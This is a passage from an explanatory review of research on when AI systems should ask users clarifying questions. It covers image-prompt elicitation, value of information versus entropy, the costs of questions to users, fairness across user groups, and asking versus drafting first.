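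In the first round, a language model rewrites Sarah's prompt in nine very different styles. Suppose she picks two of the icons. The system fills the nine places in the next round in three ways:

- It **retains** the prompts of the two icons she picked, so she can always fall back on them.
- It **aligns** three prompts with her taste. A language model compares the prompts she picked with those she passed over, in this round and earlier ones, and writes a short note on what she seems to like. It then uses the note to revise the rejected prompts.
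- It **expands** the search with four new prompts, which combine phrases from the two picked prompts and then alter them.

The system makes bigger changes when the aligned prompts have become very similar to the retained ones, because otherwise Sarah would soon see nine versions of the same icon. Finally, it checks for anything missing from her original prompt and puts it back.

Li and colleagues tested these parts with simulated users who always picked the pictures most similar to a hidden target. The full system raised similarity to the target by 19.6 percent compared with paraphrasing the prompt. Without the alignment step the improvement was 9.9 percent, and without the expansion step it was 9.4 percent. The system therefore needs both to follow the user's picks and to keep trying new things.

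They then had 16 people use APPO and three alternatives: a tool for editing prompts by hand, a system that takes written feedback, and clarifying questions based on Hahn and colleagues' method. With APPO, participants needed fewer than four rounds on average to get a picture they were satisfied with, compared with more than six for the editing tool. They also spent less time and reported less effort than with any of the alternatives. Of the 32 attempts with APPO, 30 succeeded within the limit of ten rounds. But participants felt less able to express what they wanted.

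This is evidence that clicking on pictures is less work than answering written questions, which some participants found too numerous. It is weaker evidence that clicking leads to better pictures. In the version with questions, the nine pictures came from paraphrases of the same prompt, so they probably looked much alike, while APPO's nine were designed to differ. Some of APPO's advantage may come from this wider choice, which a system that asks questions could also offer. The study also didn't test questions with pictures as answers, so it doesn't show how APPO compares with Wen and colleagues' system.

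The main weakness of picking is that a click applies to the whole picture. In one of the two failed attempts, the participant wanted many distinct features in one image. They found a promising picture early, but also picked others with extra features, hoping the system would combine them. Those pictures also had unwanted features, and the system couldn't determine which features had prompted the click. Asking about one feature at a time avoids this confusion, as long as the user's wishes can be separated into features.

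### Features that interact

Both Wen and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues assume that what a user wants is roughly a list of values that a system can ask about one by one. M R and colleagues make a related assumption when they add up the weights of the wanted details in a picture. APPO relies less on this assumption, but its language model also describes the user's taste through features such as lighting, texture and camera angle.

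Adding up a separate score for each feature does not work for every preference. Suppose Sarah likes icons that are flat drawings in bright colours or photographs in muted ones, but dislikes muted flat drawings and bright photographs. Give each icon she likes a utility of 1 and each she dislikes a utility of 0. No scores for style and colour add up to these utilities. The two icons she likes contain each of the four values (flat, photograph, bright, muted) once, and so do the two she dislikes, so adding scores would give both pairs the same total. The actual totals are 2 for the pair she likes and 0 for the pair she dislikes.

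Asking one question at a time handles this better than you would expect from the arithmetic. If Sarah picks the flat drawing first, the pictures for the colour question will all be flat drawings, and she will pick the bright one without having to judge colour by itself. This works because the system generates the pictures for each question from the whole specification and samples new descriptions after every answer.

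Suppose she later changes her mind, opens the panel and replaces "flat drawing" with "photograph". The specification still includes "bright colours", and Wen and colleagues describe no step that would ask about colour again, so she would get one of the mixtures she dislikes. A system could guard against this by asking again about any feature whose probabilities shift sharply after an edit.

The order of the questions matters for a similar reason. If the system asks about colour before style, the image model has to choose some style for the option pictures, so Sarah's answer shows which colours she likes in that style. Hahn and colleagues partly address this by having the language model give more importance to attributes that influence others. For example, a dog's breed should come before its colour, because a Samoyed is almost certainly white. This works for general facts about dogs, but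 less well for an unusual combination that only Sarah likes, because the language model has no information about it.

Some wishes are about the relation between two features. In the bedroom example, the final prompt asked for a bed frame in pastel wood that echoed the colours of the murals. The specification could include this because its values are ordinary text, so the value of one feature can refer to another. A list of features can therefore express such wishes, provided that the system offers a value of this kind or the user types it in.

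### Qualities that no single feature carries

The friendly look that Sarah can't explain might depend on a combination of rounded shapes, warm colours and soft light, and could remain even if any one of them were missing. The systems give such qualities their own entries. Wen and colleagues include mood among the features a user may care about, and Hahn and colleagues' graph has "background entities" such as mood, weather and time of day.

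This makes it possible to ask about mood, but the option pictures can no longer differ in only one respect, because an icon can't become friendlier unless its shapes, colours or light change. If Sarah picks the friendly mountain from a row of four, she may just prefer its colours. That isn't a serious problem if the system then uses the picture she picked, since she liked the whole combination.

However, Wen and colleagues' system discards the picture Sarah picks and only adds "mood: friendly" to the specification. It later writes a new prompt from that text, and the image model produces a different friendly mountain, which may lack whatever she recognised in the first one. This undermines the benefit of using pictures, which is that she doesn't have to put the quality into words. APPO does better because it keeps the full prompt of the picked picture. A system could also give the image model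 the picture itself as a reference, since many models now accept images along with text.

The icon's mood can also get lost later. Sarah might choose a sharp peak, a dark sky and heavy lettering in three separate rounds and find each acceptable, but together they could make the icon look forbidding. She would notice this only in a complete picture, so it helps to generate one every few questions rather than only at the end.

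### When the right answer is missing

Suppose Sarah wants a signpost as the main element. If none of the sampled descriptions includes one, the system gives it zero probability and doesn't offer it. Even if the language model matched public taste perfectly and 1 in 20 people wanted a signpost, all 20 descriptions would lack one by chance about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

The "Other" option exists for such cases, but the 64 participants in Wen and colleagues' study rarely used it. They chose it for only 31 of 676 questions, or 4.6 percent, and 46 of them never chose it. Wen and colleagues note that the listed options may usually have been good enough, or that people may have settled for one because typing takes more effort than clicking. A few participants said the options didn't capture what they wanted. If Sarah settles for the mountain, the system treats her choice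 as certain and then asks about the mountain's shape.

The questions can also miss a whole feature. Participants added 98 entries to the panel themselves, three times the number of "Other" answers. This suggests that missing features were a bigger problem than missing values, although some participants may have found it quicker to type what they wanted than to wait for the right question. Either way, the editable panel seems to fill more of the gaps in the questions than "Other" does.

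Neither of them helps a user who can't name what she wants. That problem caused APPO's other failure. A participant wanted Jörmungandr, the giant serpent of Norse mythology, but couldn't remember the name, so they asked for a big creature with a coiled body, sharp teeth and scary eyes. The system tried several kinds of fantasy creature but didn't find the right one in ten rounds. As M R and colleagues point out, APPO assumes that the first prompt already contains the essential elements. Its search can refine the style of a serpent far more easily than it can find a particular one.

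A question in words would probably have worked better. If the system had asked whether the creature came from a myth, a language model could have suggested a few names, and the participant might have recognised the right one. M R and colleagues speculate that questions and picking could work together. For Sarah, that might mean a question that brings out the signpost, then a set of pictures from which she picks the friendly-looking one.

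## What one question is worth

The weighted entropy that Wen and colleagues use to rank questions is only a stand-in for how much an answer would improve the picture. The value of information measures that improvement directly, as a rise in expected utility. M R and colleagues write it as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U_u(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U_u(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a question the system could ask, and o is the user's answer. U_u(y) is the utility of output y for user u. E is a probability-weighted average, and max_y means the system picks the output with the highest expected utility. In the first term, the system picks an output separately for each answer, and E_o averages the results over the answers the user might give. In the second term, it picks one output without an answer.

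In the earlier example, the main element of Sarah's icon had a weight of 0.75 and the background colour 0.25. The best guess, a mountain on green, had an expected utility of 0.525. If the system asks about the main element, it will get that right whatever she says, so the best expected utility rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. The question is worth the difference, 0.375. Asking about the colour instead would raise the expected utility to 0.625, so that question is worth 0.10. Asking both raises it to the maximum of 1, so together they are worth 0.475 and no further question could add anything.

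Decision theorists call this upper limit the value of perfect information. *Act or Clarify* (2026) proposes that people use a similar measure, asking a question when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do if they knew everything.

In theory, if asking takes no time or effort and the user answers truthfully, a question can't make the expected outcome worse. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the standard proof. The system can always ignore the answer and produce the output it would have produced anyway. Averaged over the possible answers, that output is as good as it was before the question, and switching to a better one after some answers raises the average. The proof assumes that the system updates its probabilities correctly and then picks the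 best output, and real systems do neither perfectly.

### Value and entropy

Suppose the system is considering two more features of the icon, and a wrong guess about either means a loss of 1. One is lettering, where Sarah wants none with probability 0.8 and the club's initials with probability 0.2. The other is what stands beside the mountain. She wants nothing there with probability 0.91, and each of nine objects, such as a sun, a tree or a flag, with probability 0.01.

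Both answers have an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so a rule based on entropy can't choose between the questions. But if the system guesses, it will be wrong about the lettering 20 percent of the time and about the extra object 9 percent of the time. An answer removes that risk, so asking about the lettering is worth 0.20 and asking about the object is worth 0.09.

In simple cases like this, the value of a question is the feature's weight times the probability that the best guess is wrong. How the unlikely options divide the remaining probability has a large effect on entropy but none on this value, since the system would make the same guess anyway. The nine unlikely objects account for 0.60 of the 0.72 bits of entropy, because telling them apart takes a lot of information.

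Ranking questions by entropy can also put them in the wrong order. If 16 of 20 sampled descriptions agree on a feature and the other four all differ, the entropy is 1.12 bits and the question is worth 0.20. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, but asking about it is worth 0.50. With equal weights, Wen and colleagues' rule would pick the less valuable question, even with their limit of five answers.

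The weights in their rule do prevent the worse mistake of starting with something as trivial as the bootlace. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that without such weights, a system that chooses what to find out by information gain (the expected drop in entropy) may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

Some questions have no value however uncertain the answer is. If the image model can make only opaque pictures, asking Sarah whether she wants a transparent background can't change her icon. If she is equally likely to say yes or no, her answer has an entropy of 1 bit, but the question's value is still zero. The question would become useful if the system could switch to an image model that can make transparent backgrounds, because a question's value depends on which outputs are possible. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent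 choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal more about her than asking when she has to arrive, but only the second answer helps the agent choose.

Even an answer about the right subject is worthless if it can't change the decision. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) analyses decisions such as whether to treat a patient, where treatment makes sense only if the probability of disease is above some threshold. If the probability will stay above the threshold whatever a test finds, the test has no value for that decision.

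Entropy is also misleading when a system measures it over outputs. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the same request and groups the answers by meaning. Entropy is higher when the answers differ more, and the method selects the question that lowers it most. But if someone asks for a limerick about rain, the models will write very different limericks, so entropy will be high even though any of them might do. *CLAIM* partly addresses this by having another model judge whether the request lacks essential information.

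Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that a question's value equals its information gain in one special case, when utility is the logarithm of the probability the system assigns to the user's true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure for a system whose only job is to know what Sarah wants. But Sarah needs an icon, and a system can make a good one while still unsure about much else that she wants.

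### Questions that help only together

The formula calculates a question's value as if the system will act right after the answer. Suppose the new icon can be light or dark, and the wrong choice means a loss of 1. The club already has a newsletter icon, but the system doesn't know whether it is light or dark, or whether Sarah wants the new one to match it or contrast with it. In each case, the two possibilities are equally likely.

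Neither answer helps by itself. If Sarah says "match", the new icon is still as likely to be light as dark. The formula gives each question a value of zero, so a system that values them one at a time will ask neither. Together, the two answers determine whether the icon should be light or dark, and the pair is worth 0.50. Asking "Match or contrast?" is useful only because it makes the question about the newsletter icon useful. Weighted entropy does better here because each answer has an entropy of 1 bit, so the rule would favour asking as long as it gave the questions some weight.

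Boutilier described this problem, in which a system stops asking too soon. Heckerman and colleagues had pointed out that the one-step method is also inconsistent, because it calculates the value of each observation as if it were the last, then repeats the calculation and allows another. The full solution is to calculate the value of every possible sequence of questions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially. There are 30,240 ways to choose five questions from ten and put them in order.

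In Heckerman and colleagues' compromise, the system first ranks the questions by one-step value minus cost. If none is worth asking alone, it values the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth its total cost, the system asks the top question and starts again. This would find Sarah's pair if both questions ranked near the top. If they ranked near the bottom, the first set to contain both would also contain many others, and its total cost might exceed its value.

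The one-step method is not guaranteed in general to come close to the best sequence. Krause and Guestrin explain why in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014). When every new observation adds less than the one before, always picking the best next observation achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible total. Value of information doesn't follow this pattern, because it can take several observations to change a decision.

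The loss may still be small in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which the one-step method did not make diagnoses much less accurate. A system that asks in ordinary language can also merge two questions into one, for example by asking "Should the icon be light or dark?" This works if Sarah can answer without first thinking about the newsletter.

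The one-step values, 0 and 0.50 in the example, add up correctly over a whole conversation because the best expected outcome after one answer is the starting point for the next question. M R and colleagues rely on this when they train a model on the final result of each conversation, which gives a question credit for what it makes possible later.

### Simulating the answers

For a real request, the system doesn't know the probabilities or utilities in the formula. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, uses a language model to estimate them. In their main test, it worked as follows:

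1. The language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates the answer a user would give under each of the guesses.
3. After each simulated answer, it revises the guesses, writes the reply it would then give, and estimates how well that reply would satisfy the user.
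4. It averages these estimates for each question and subtracts a cost for long messages.
5. It estimates the result of replying immediately in the same way, and asks the best question only if asking comes out ahead.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the average in step 4, before costs, the "value of information". They don't subtract the result of replying now, but step 5 compares the average with that result, so the decision is the same.

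The test used ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user, and compared REVOIR with REIGN, a version that values questions by information gain instead. With a small language model and the tightest limits on message length, the systems each asked roughly two questions. A language model judge scored REVOIR's answers 0.537 out of 1 and REIGN's 0.526. With the loosest limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, while REIGN asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer scored 0.619.

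The main benefit of using value was therefore fewer questions. The differences in quality are too small to mean much, since the judge agreed with people in only 41 of the 57 comparisons where people preferred one answer. When users could correct a wrong answer, REIGN's best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.577 against 0.569), but REIGN needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

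With another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering without asking scored higher than every system that asked. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise long answers, so asking which version the user meant would have added little. Sarah's icon can't cover every possibility this way.

The second test involved cooking tasks for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of the preferences of people it had not seen before. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. This is a much larger improvement, but the test didn't include REIGN, so other parts of REVOIR may explain it.

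Estimates of a question's value can also be too high. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure, which matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a guessing game with a large penalty for each question, it averaged −0.96 points, though never asking would have earned 0. With accurate estimates, it should have averaged at least 0.

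### Rewarding information gain

Simulating answers also takes a lot of computation. REVOIR used between 11,000 and 22,000 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for a simple agent using the same model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small language model, the clarifier, to write informative questions directly. The clarifier accompanies an agent that handles customer-service requests and can ask the user a question after each of the agent's actions.

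Calculating the expected information gain exactly would require averaging over all possible goals and answers. During training, however, the researchers know the user's true goal, so they can measure how much easier its text is to predict after an answer:

reward = [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)] / L

Here G\* is the text of the true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. The reward is zero without a question and negative when the exchange makes the true goal look less likely. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 after 200 training steps, so an exchange then made each token of the goal about 16 percent more likely on average. Like the value of information, the reward measures a change from before the exchange to after it, but the change is in knowledge of the goal, not success at the task.

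Deng and colleagues then measured success directly, on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks with simulated users. Averaged over five agents, the clarifier raised the success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps in total. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions and lowered the success rate to 23.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where the success rate rose by 5.4 percentage points, or fewer than three tasks per agent.

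Deng and colleagues also gave one agent the full request at the start. Its success rate rose only from 15.4 to 18 percent, about the same as the 17.8 percent it reached with the clarifier. Even complete information helped little because the agent failed most tasks for other reasons. In another test, allowing more questions raised success to over 21 percent, but beyond a certain point success levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the agent. The proof that free information can't hurt doesn't apply to an agent that uses the information badly.

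Huang and colleagues account for this by defining the value of a question for a particular agent. They continue the same simulated conversation several times with the question and several times without it, then subtract the average result without the question from the average result with it. If two agents receive the same useful answer and one ignores it, the question has value only for the agent that uses it.

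They used these values to train a small model, which completed 63.7 percent of travel-planning tasks, compared with 43.8 percent for a model trained with Deng and colleagues' reward. The two methods differ in other ways too, so a second experiment, which changed only the measure used to select the questions the model practised on, is more informative. Value gave better results than information gain in all six settings. Compared with no guidance, information gain helped in four settings but lowered success by 3.3 and 2.0 percentage points in the other two, possibly because the model used turns to ask informative questions when it needed those turns to finish the task.

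## When guessing is better than asking

A question can improve the output and still not be worth asking, because answering it takes the user's time. Park and colleagues include this time in a mathematical model of a user and a system. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows when a system should guess and which users are worse off when it does.

### The two-cluster model

Suppose a traveller asks for a plan and leaves n features open, each with a cheap option and an expensive one. Travellers fall into two clusters. Budget travellers usually want the cheap option and luxury travellers the expensive one, but each preference is flipped with probability p, which is less than 0.5. If p is 0.1 and there are ten features, a budget traveller wants the expensive option for one feature on average.

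The system knows p and the size of each cluster, but it doesn't know which cluster this traveller belongs to. It asks about k features, gets those right, and guesses the others. If B of the guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

U = n − k − B

Answering a question therefore burdens the user as much as a wrong guess does. The system can ask only about single features, not about the cluster. Park and colleagues point out that a cluster may have no obvious name and people may not want to reveal how much money they have. For emails, users might dislike being asked whether a message is polite, but they can easily say whether it should open with a greeting.

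### One question about ten features

If the clusters are the same size, a system that asks nothing gets each feature right half the time, so its expected utility is n/2, or 5 for ten features.

If the system asks one question, its best policy is to guess that the other n − 1 features have the same value as the answer. Such a guess is right if neither preference flipped, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both did, which has probability p². Together these make 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the expected utility is

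(n − 1)(1 − 2p(1 − p))

With n = 10 and p = 0.1, this is 9 × 0.82 = 7.38, much better than 5. With p = 0.4, it is 9 × 0.52 = 4.68, which is less than 5, so the system should guess. The two policies are equally good when p is 1/3.

A guess about the feature in question would be wrong half the time, so asking about it reduces the expected penalty for wrong guesses by 0.5 but adds a penalty of 1. Any net benefit must therefore come from better guesses about the other nine features. At p = 0.1, the chance of a wrong guess about each of them falls from 0.5 to 0.18, which reduces the expected penalty by another 2.88. At p = 0.4, the chance falls only to 0.48, which reduces the penalty by 0.18.

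A second question isn't worth asking even at p = 0.1. If the second answer agrees with the first, the system makes the same guesses as before. If it disagrees, the system again has no information about the cluster. Its guesses are no more accurate on average than after one question, and the expected utility falls to 8 × 0.82 = 6.56.

### A majority and a minority

Suppose that 90 percent of travellers are budget travellers and 10 percent are luxury travellers, with ten features and p = 0.1. A system that asks nothing picks the cheap option for every feature. Each pick is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the expected utility is 8.2.

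One question lowers this to 7.38. If the traveller chooses the cheap option, the system makes the same guess it would have made without asking. If she chooses the expensive one, she may be a luxury traveller with typical tastes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or a budget traveller who wants to splurge on this feature (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). These are equally likely, so the system has no better guess to switch to.

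Asking nothing is best on average, but the results differ greatly between the clusters. Budget travellers get 9 and luxury travellers get 1.

| Policy | Budget travellers (90%) | Luxury travellers (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Ask once and ignore the answer | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.38 |
| Ask once and follow the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

A system that asks once and follows the answer treats the clusters equally. Compared with asking nothing, this lowers utility by 1.62 for each of nine budget travellers and raises it by 6.38 for one luxury traveller. A system that maximises average utility won't do this. The luxury travellers do badly under that system even though it has exact information about how many of them there are and what they tend to like, so better data about public taste wouldn't help them.

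Whether to ask also depends on the number of open features, n. If preferences never flip and the split is 90 to 10, one answer reveals the cluster and yields n − 1, while guessing yields 0.9n. Asking is therefore better only if there are more than ten features. With 30 features, it yields 29 against 27. Park and colleagues find that with 30 features, two questions are best for some intermediate values of p and of the split. A complicated request can therefore justify questions that would be a nuisance for a simple one.

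Guessing also makes outputs more alike. A system that asks nothing gives all these travellers the same plan, although only about 31 percent of them want exactly that plan. If it asks once and follows the answer, it produces two plans. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that real language models give very similar responses to open-ended requests, where people may disagree about which of two equally good responses they prefer. The traveller model suggests one explanation besides the language models' own tendencies, which is that a system without information about the individual has no basis for varying its output.

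### Aversion to inequality

To give more weight to the people who do badly, Park and colleagues replace average utility with a measure of welfare:

W = E[sum over users of U^(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The number γ sets the aversion to inequality. At γ = 0, the formula adds up everyone's utility. As γ grows, low utilities get more weight, and in the limit only the worst-off users matter.

In the 90 to 10 split, if we assume for simplicity that everyone in a cluster gets the cluster's average, a population with utilities of 9 and 1 is as well off at γ = 1 as one in which everybody gets 7.2. At γ = 2, it is only as well off as one in which everybody gets 5. Asking once and following the answer gives everybody 7.38, which is slightly better at γ = 1 and much better at γ = 2. Park and colleagues apply the formula to each user's actual result instead of a cluster's average, so their measure also includes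 the effect of bad luck within a cluster.

Aversion to inequality changes the system's guesses as well as the number of questions it asks. A system that maximises average utility guesses every remaining feature to suit one cluster. A system more averse to inequality mixes cheap and expensive options, so that fewer people get a plan they dislike in every respect.

As γ increases, the best number of questions can rise and then fall. For equal clusters, 25 features and p = 0.1, it is 4 at γ = 2, 6 at γ = 5 and 2 at γ = 10. The variety of the outputs also rises and then falls, with an entropy of 1.23, 2.42 and then 1.50 bits. More concern for fairness doesn't always produce more varied outputs, because a system that asks fewer questions has less information with which to vary them.

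The fall occurs because each question lowers the user's utility as much as a wrong guess does. A user therefore ends up with a utility of 0 if the system guesses wrong on every feature it didn't ask about, and also if it asks about every feature, even though the plan is then perfect. When γ is very large, only the number of users with a utility of 0 matters. With ten features, equal clusters and p = 0.1, a system that asks nothing can guess five features each way, and it will then be wrong about everything for only about 6 users in a million. Each of the first few questions doubles that number, because the risk is spread over fewer guesses, so the system should ask nothing when γ is that large.

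By this formula, a traveller who answers ten questions and gets a perfect plan is no better off than one whose plan is wrong in every detail. The calculation is correct, but few people would accept it as a reason to stop asking questions.

### Sushi rankings

Park and colleagues also tested the idea on real preferences, with a dataset of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. The system had to identify all ten preferences, and a decision tree chose the order of the questions by information gain. After k answers, the system filled in the most likely values for the rest. The penalty for each question was 0.3 instead of 1.

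At γ = 0, asking one or two questions didn't improve welfare over asking none, and the best number was 4. The best number rose to 9 at γ = 5 and to 10 at γ = 10. Four questions gave the highest average utility but left large differences between people, while ten gave everyone the same utility, 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7. Because this is well above zero, asking all ten questions protects the worst-off person, and the best number doesn't fall again as γ increases.

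The last step, from 9 to 10, is doubtful. Everybody has exactly two favourites in this coding, so nine answers always determine the tenth preference. A system that used this fact would stop after nine questions and give everyone 7.3. The tenth question probably looks useful only because of how the system made its guesses. The rise from 4 to 9 is better evidence that concern for inequality can justify more questions. We can't learn much from this test about how many questions a real system should ask, because the penalty of 0.3 was an assumption and nobody actually had to answer anything.

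### What a question costs the user

Whether to ask depends heavily on how much of a burden answering is for the user. In the example with equal clusters and p = 0.1, one question prevents 3.38 wrong guesses on average, so it would be worth asking even if answering were three times as bad as a wrong guess. At p = 0.4, it prevents 0.68, and with the 90 to 10 split, only 0.18. These questions would be worth asking only if they were very easy to answer.

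Recent measurements suggest that a few good questions don't burden users much. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a group dinner. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants were more satisfied (5.3 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood them better. Only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort. They also requested changes because of taste after 11 percent of responses, compared with 19 percent in the other group. However, the researchers had screened the questions for quality, and each offered only two options, so this was about the least demanding form of questioning possible.

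The same experiment showed a drawback that Park and colleagues' model leaves out. Two of the three responses each participant saw broke a stated requirement. For example, one recommended a smart lock that would take two weeks to install when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty responses unchanged, while the others accepted 39 percent. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

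Their trust in the assistant was no higher, so they may have felt that those parts were settled. The responses also matched their stated preferences, whereas the other group got a random choice among the acceptable options. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this better fit may explain some of the effect. Either way, a system that asks questions has more reason to check its own work.

The burden on the user also depends on how the system asks questions, and much of it seems to come from the back-and-forth. *Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that puts questions that don't depend on one another into a single table and leaves dependent ones for later. A travel assistant, for instance, should settle the destination before it suggests activities. In a study with 20 participants, people finished 34.8 percent faster with this system than with one that asked mostly one question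 at a time. On a set of complex requests, the table-based system asked about six questions in 1.6 turns of conversation, while the other asked about seven in 5.9 turns.

Liao and colleagues also collected ratings every two turns. Ratings of two of the three rival systems fell between the fourth and sixth turns, while ratings of their own system, Prism, rose. Participants seem to have used the systems in the same order, with Prism first, so tiredness may explain part of its advantage. The order matters even more for the brain activity the study recorded, which rose steadily from one system to the next.

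A question can also hold up other work. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider a person who oversees several AI agents, and they separate the burdens of interrupting the person, answering and waiting. One agent building a sales report may need to know which time zone defines a business day, while another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Answering either question first delays the other. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each agent separately can always give the best order. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the questions led to a total burden 18 to 31 percent lower on average than three common rules did. They also show that an agent with other work to do may gain by asking early, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working.

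People's patience with questions also depends on what the system is making. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that participants saw little reason for a system to keep asking about something they would use only briefly. For example, Sarah might gladly answer six questions about her club's permanent logo but resent answering two about an icon for Saturday's walk.

### When the system misjudges public taste

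Park and colleagues' model assumes that the system knows the true distribution of preferences, which they acknowledge is a limitation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the actions that language models recommend in everyday situations with what people prefer. Where people were split about evenly, many models recommended the same action almost every time. The recommendations didn't balance out across models, either.

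Language models seem to represent public opinion more accurately when they estimate it than when they answer survey questions themselves. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that when a model is asked what percentage of a group holds each opinion, its estimates are closer to the real figures than the probabilities of its own answers, which concentrate on one or two options. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) similarly finds that models trained to be assistants estimate the spread of opinions well when asked directly, but roughly double the differences between groups when they play survey respondents. These tests concern opinions rather than taste in icons, but they suggest that a system should ask a language model for percentages instead of having it invent typical users, as Wen and colleagues' system does.

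The two-cluster model illustrates how much utility such errors can lose. Suppose the clusters are equal in size and p is 0.1, but the system estimates that 90 percent of users belong to one cluster. It asks nothing and achieves a utility of 5 instead of the 8.2 it predicted, when one question would have given 7.38. Now suppose p is 0.4 but the system estimates it as 0.1, which exaggerates how much the clusters differ. It asks one question and achieves 4.68, when asking nothing would have given 5. In this example, overestimating how many users belong to one cluster loses 2.38, while exaggerating the difference between clusters loses only 0.32. Models make the first error when they recommend the same action to everyone.

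### Wrong answers and wasted questions

Park and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, but their result doesn't depend heavily on this when preferences are closely correlated. With equal clusters, ten features and p = 0.1, one question gives 7.38 if answers are always right and about 6.7 if one answer in ten is wrong. Asking remains better than guessing until about 35 percent of answers are wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise found that REVOIR still performed well in a test with an inattentive simulated user.

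Poorly chosen questions may be a bigger problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated and 23 percent had nothing to do with any requirement. In Park and colleagues' model, every question settles one feature, but a question about something the user has already said burdens the user just as much without settling anything.

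Nine percent of the answers in this test conflicted with the task, and attempts with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. A real person might have told the agent to use whatever year was available. Still, users can't be expected to know what the website contains, so the agent should have checked it before asking.

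### Asking first or drafting first

So far we have assumed that the system has only one chance to get the output right, but in practice it can often produce a draft and let the user correct it. Suppose its best guess is wrong with probability w, answering a question takes the user effort q, and correcting a draft takes effort c. Drafting first then takes the user w × c on average, which is less effort than asking first whenever w × c is less than q.

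Half of the people who make Sarah's request want a mountain, so a system that draws one is wrong half the time. Asking about the main element first saves her effort only if correcting the icon takes more than twice as much effort as answering. For the background colour, the best guess is right 60 percent of the time, so a correction would have to take more than 2.5 times as much effort as an answer. If the image model takes only a few seconds per picture, drafting first will often take her less effort than answering questions.

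REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating how the user would answer a question and how the user would correct a draft. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in their test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked the user fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections combined. A correction could have supplied the information that the other methods asked for in their extra questions.

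People who use agents regularly also seem to prefer letting the agent start and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, although experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. The agent still asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary.

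Drafting first saves the majority an unnecessary question but leaves people with unusual tastes to do most of the correcting. In the 90 to 10 example, the first plan contains on average one mistake for a budget traveller and nine for a luxury traveller. A luxury traveller who doesn't correct them is left with a utility of 1. Drafting is fairer if the system treats one correction as evidence about the other features and revises them all.

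It also works badly when a task is long. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the work. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one set of tasks where the missing information was about the goal, agents solved 78 percent when they received it after 10 percent of the work, almost as many as with complete instructions. They solved 50 percent when they received it after 30 percent of the work, and 39 percent when they received it after 70 percent, about the same as without it.

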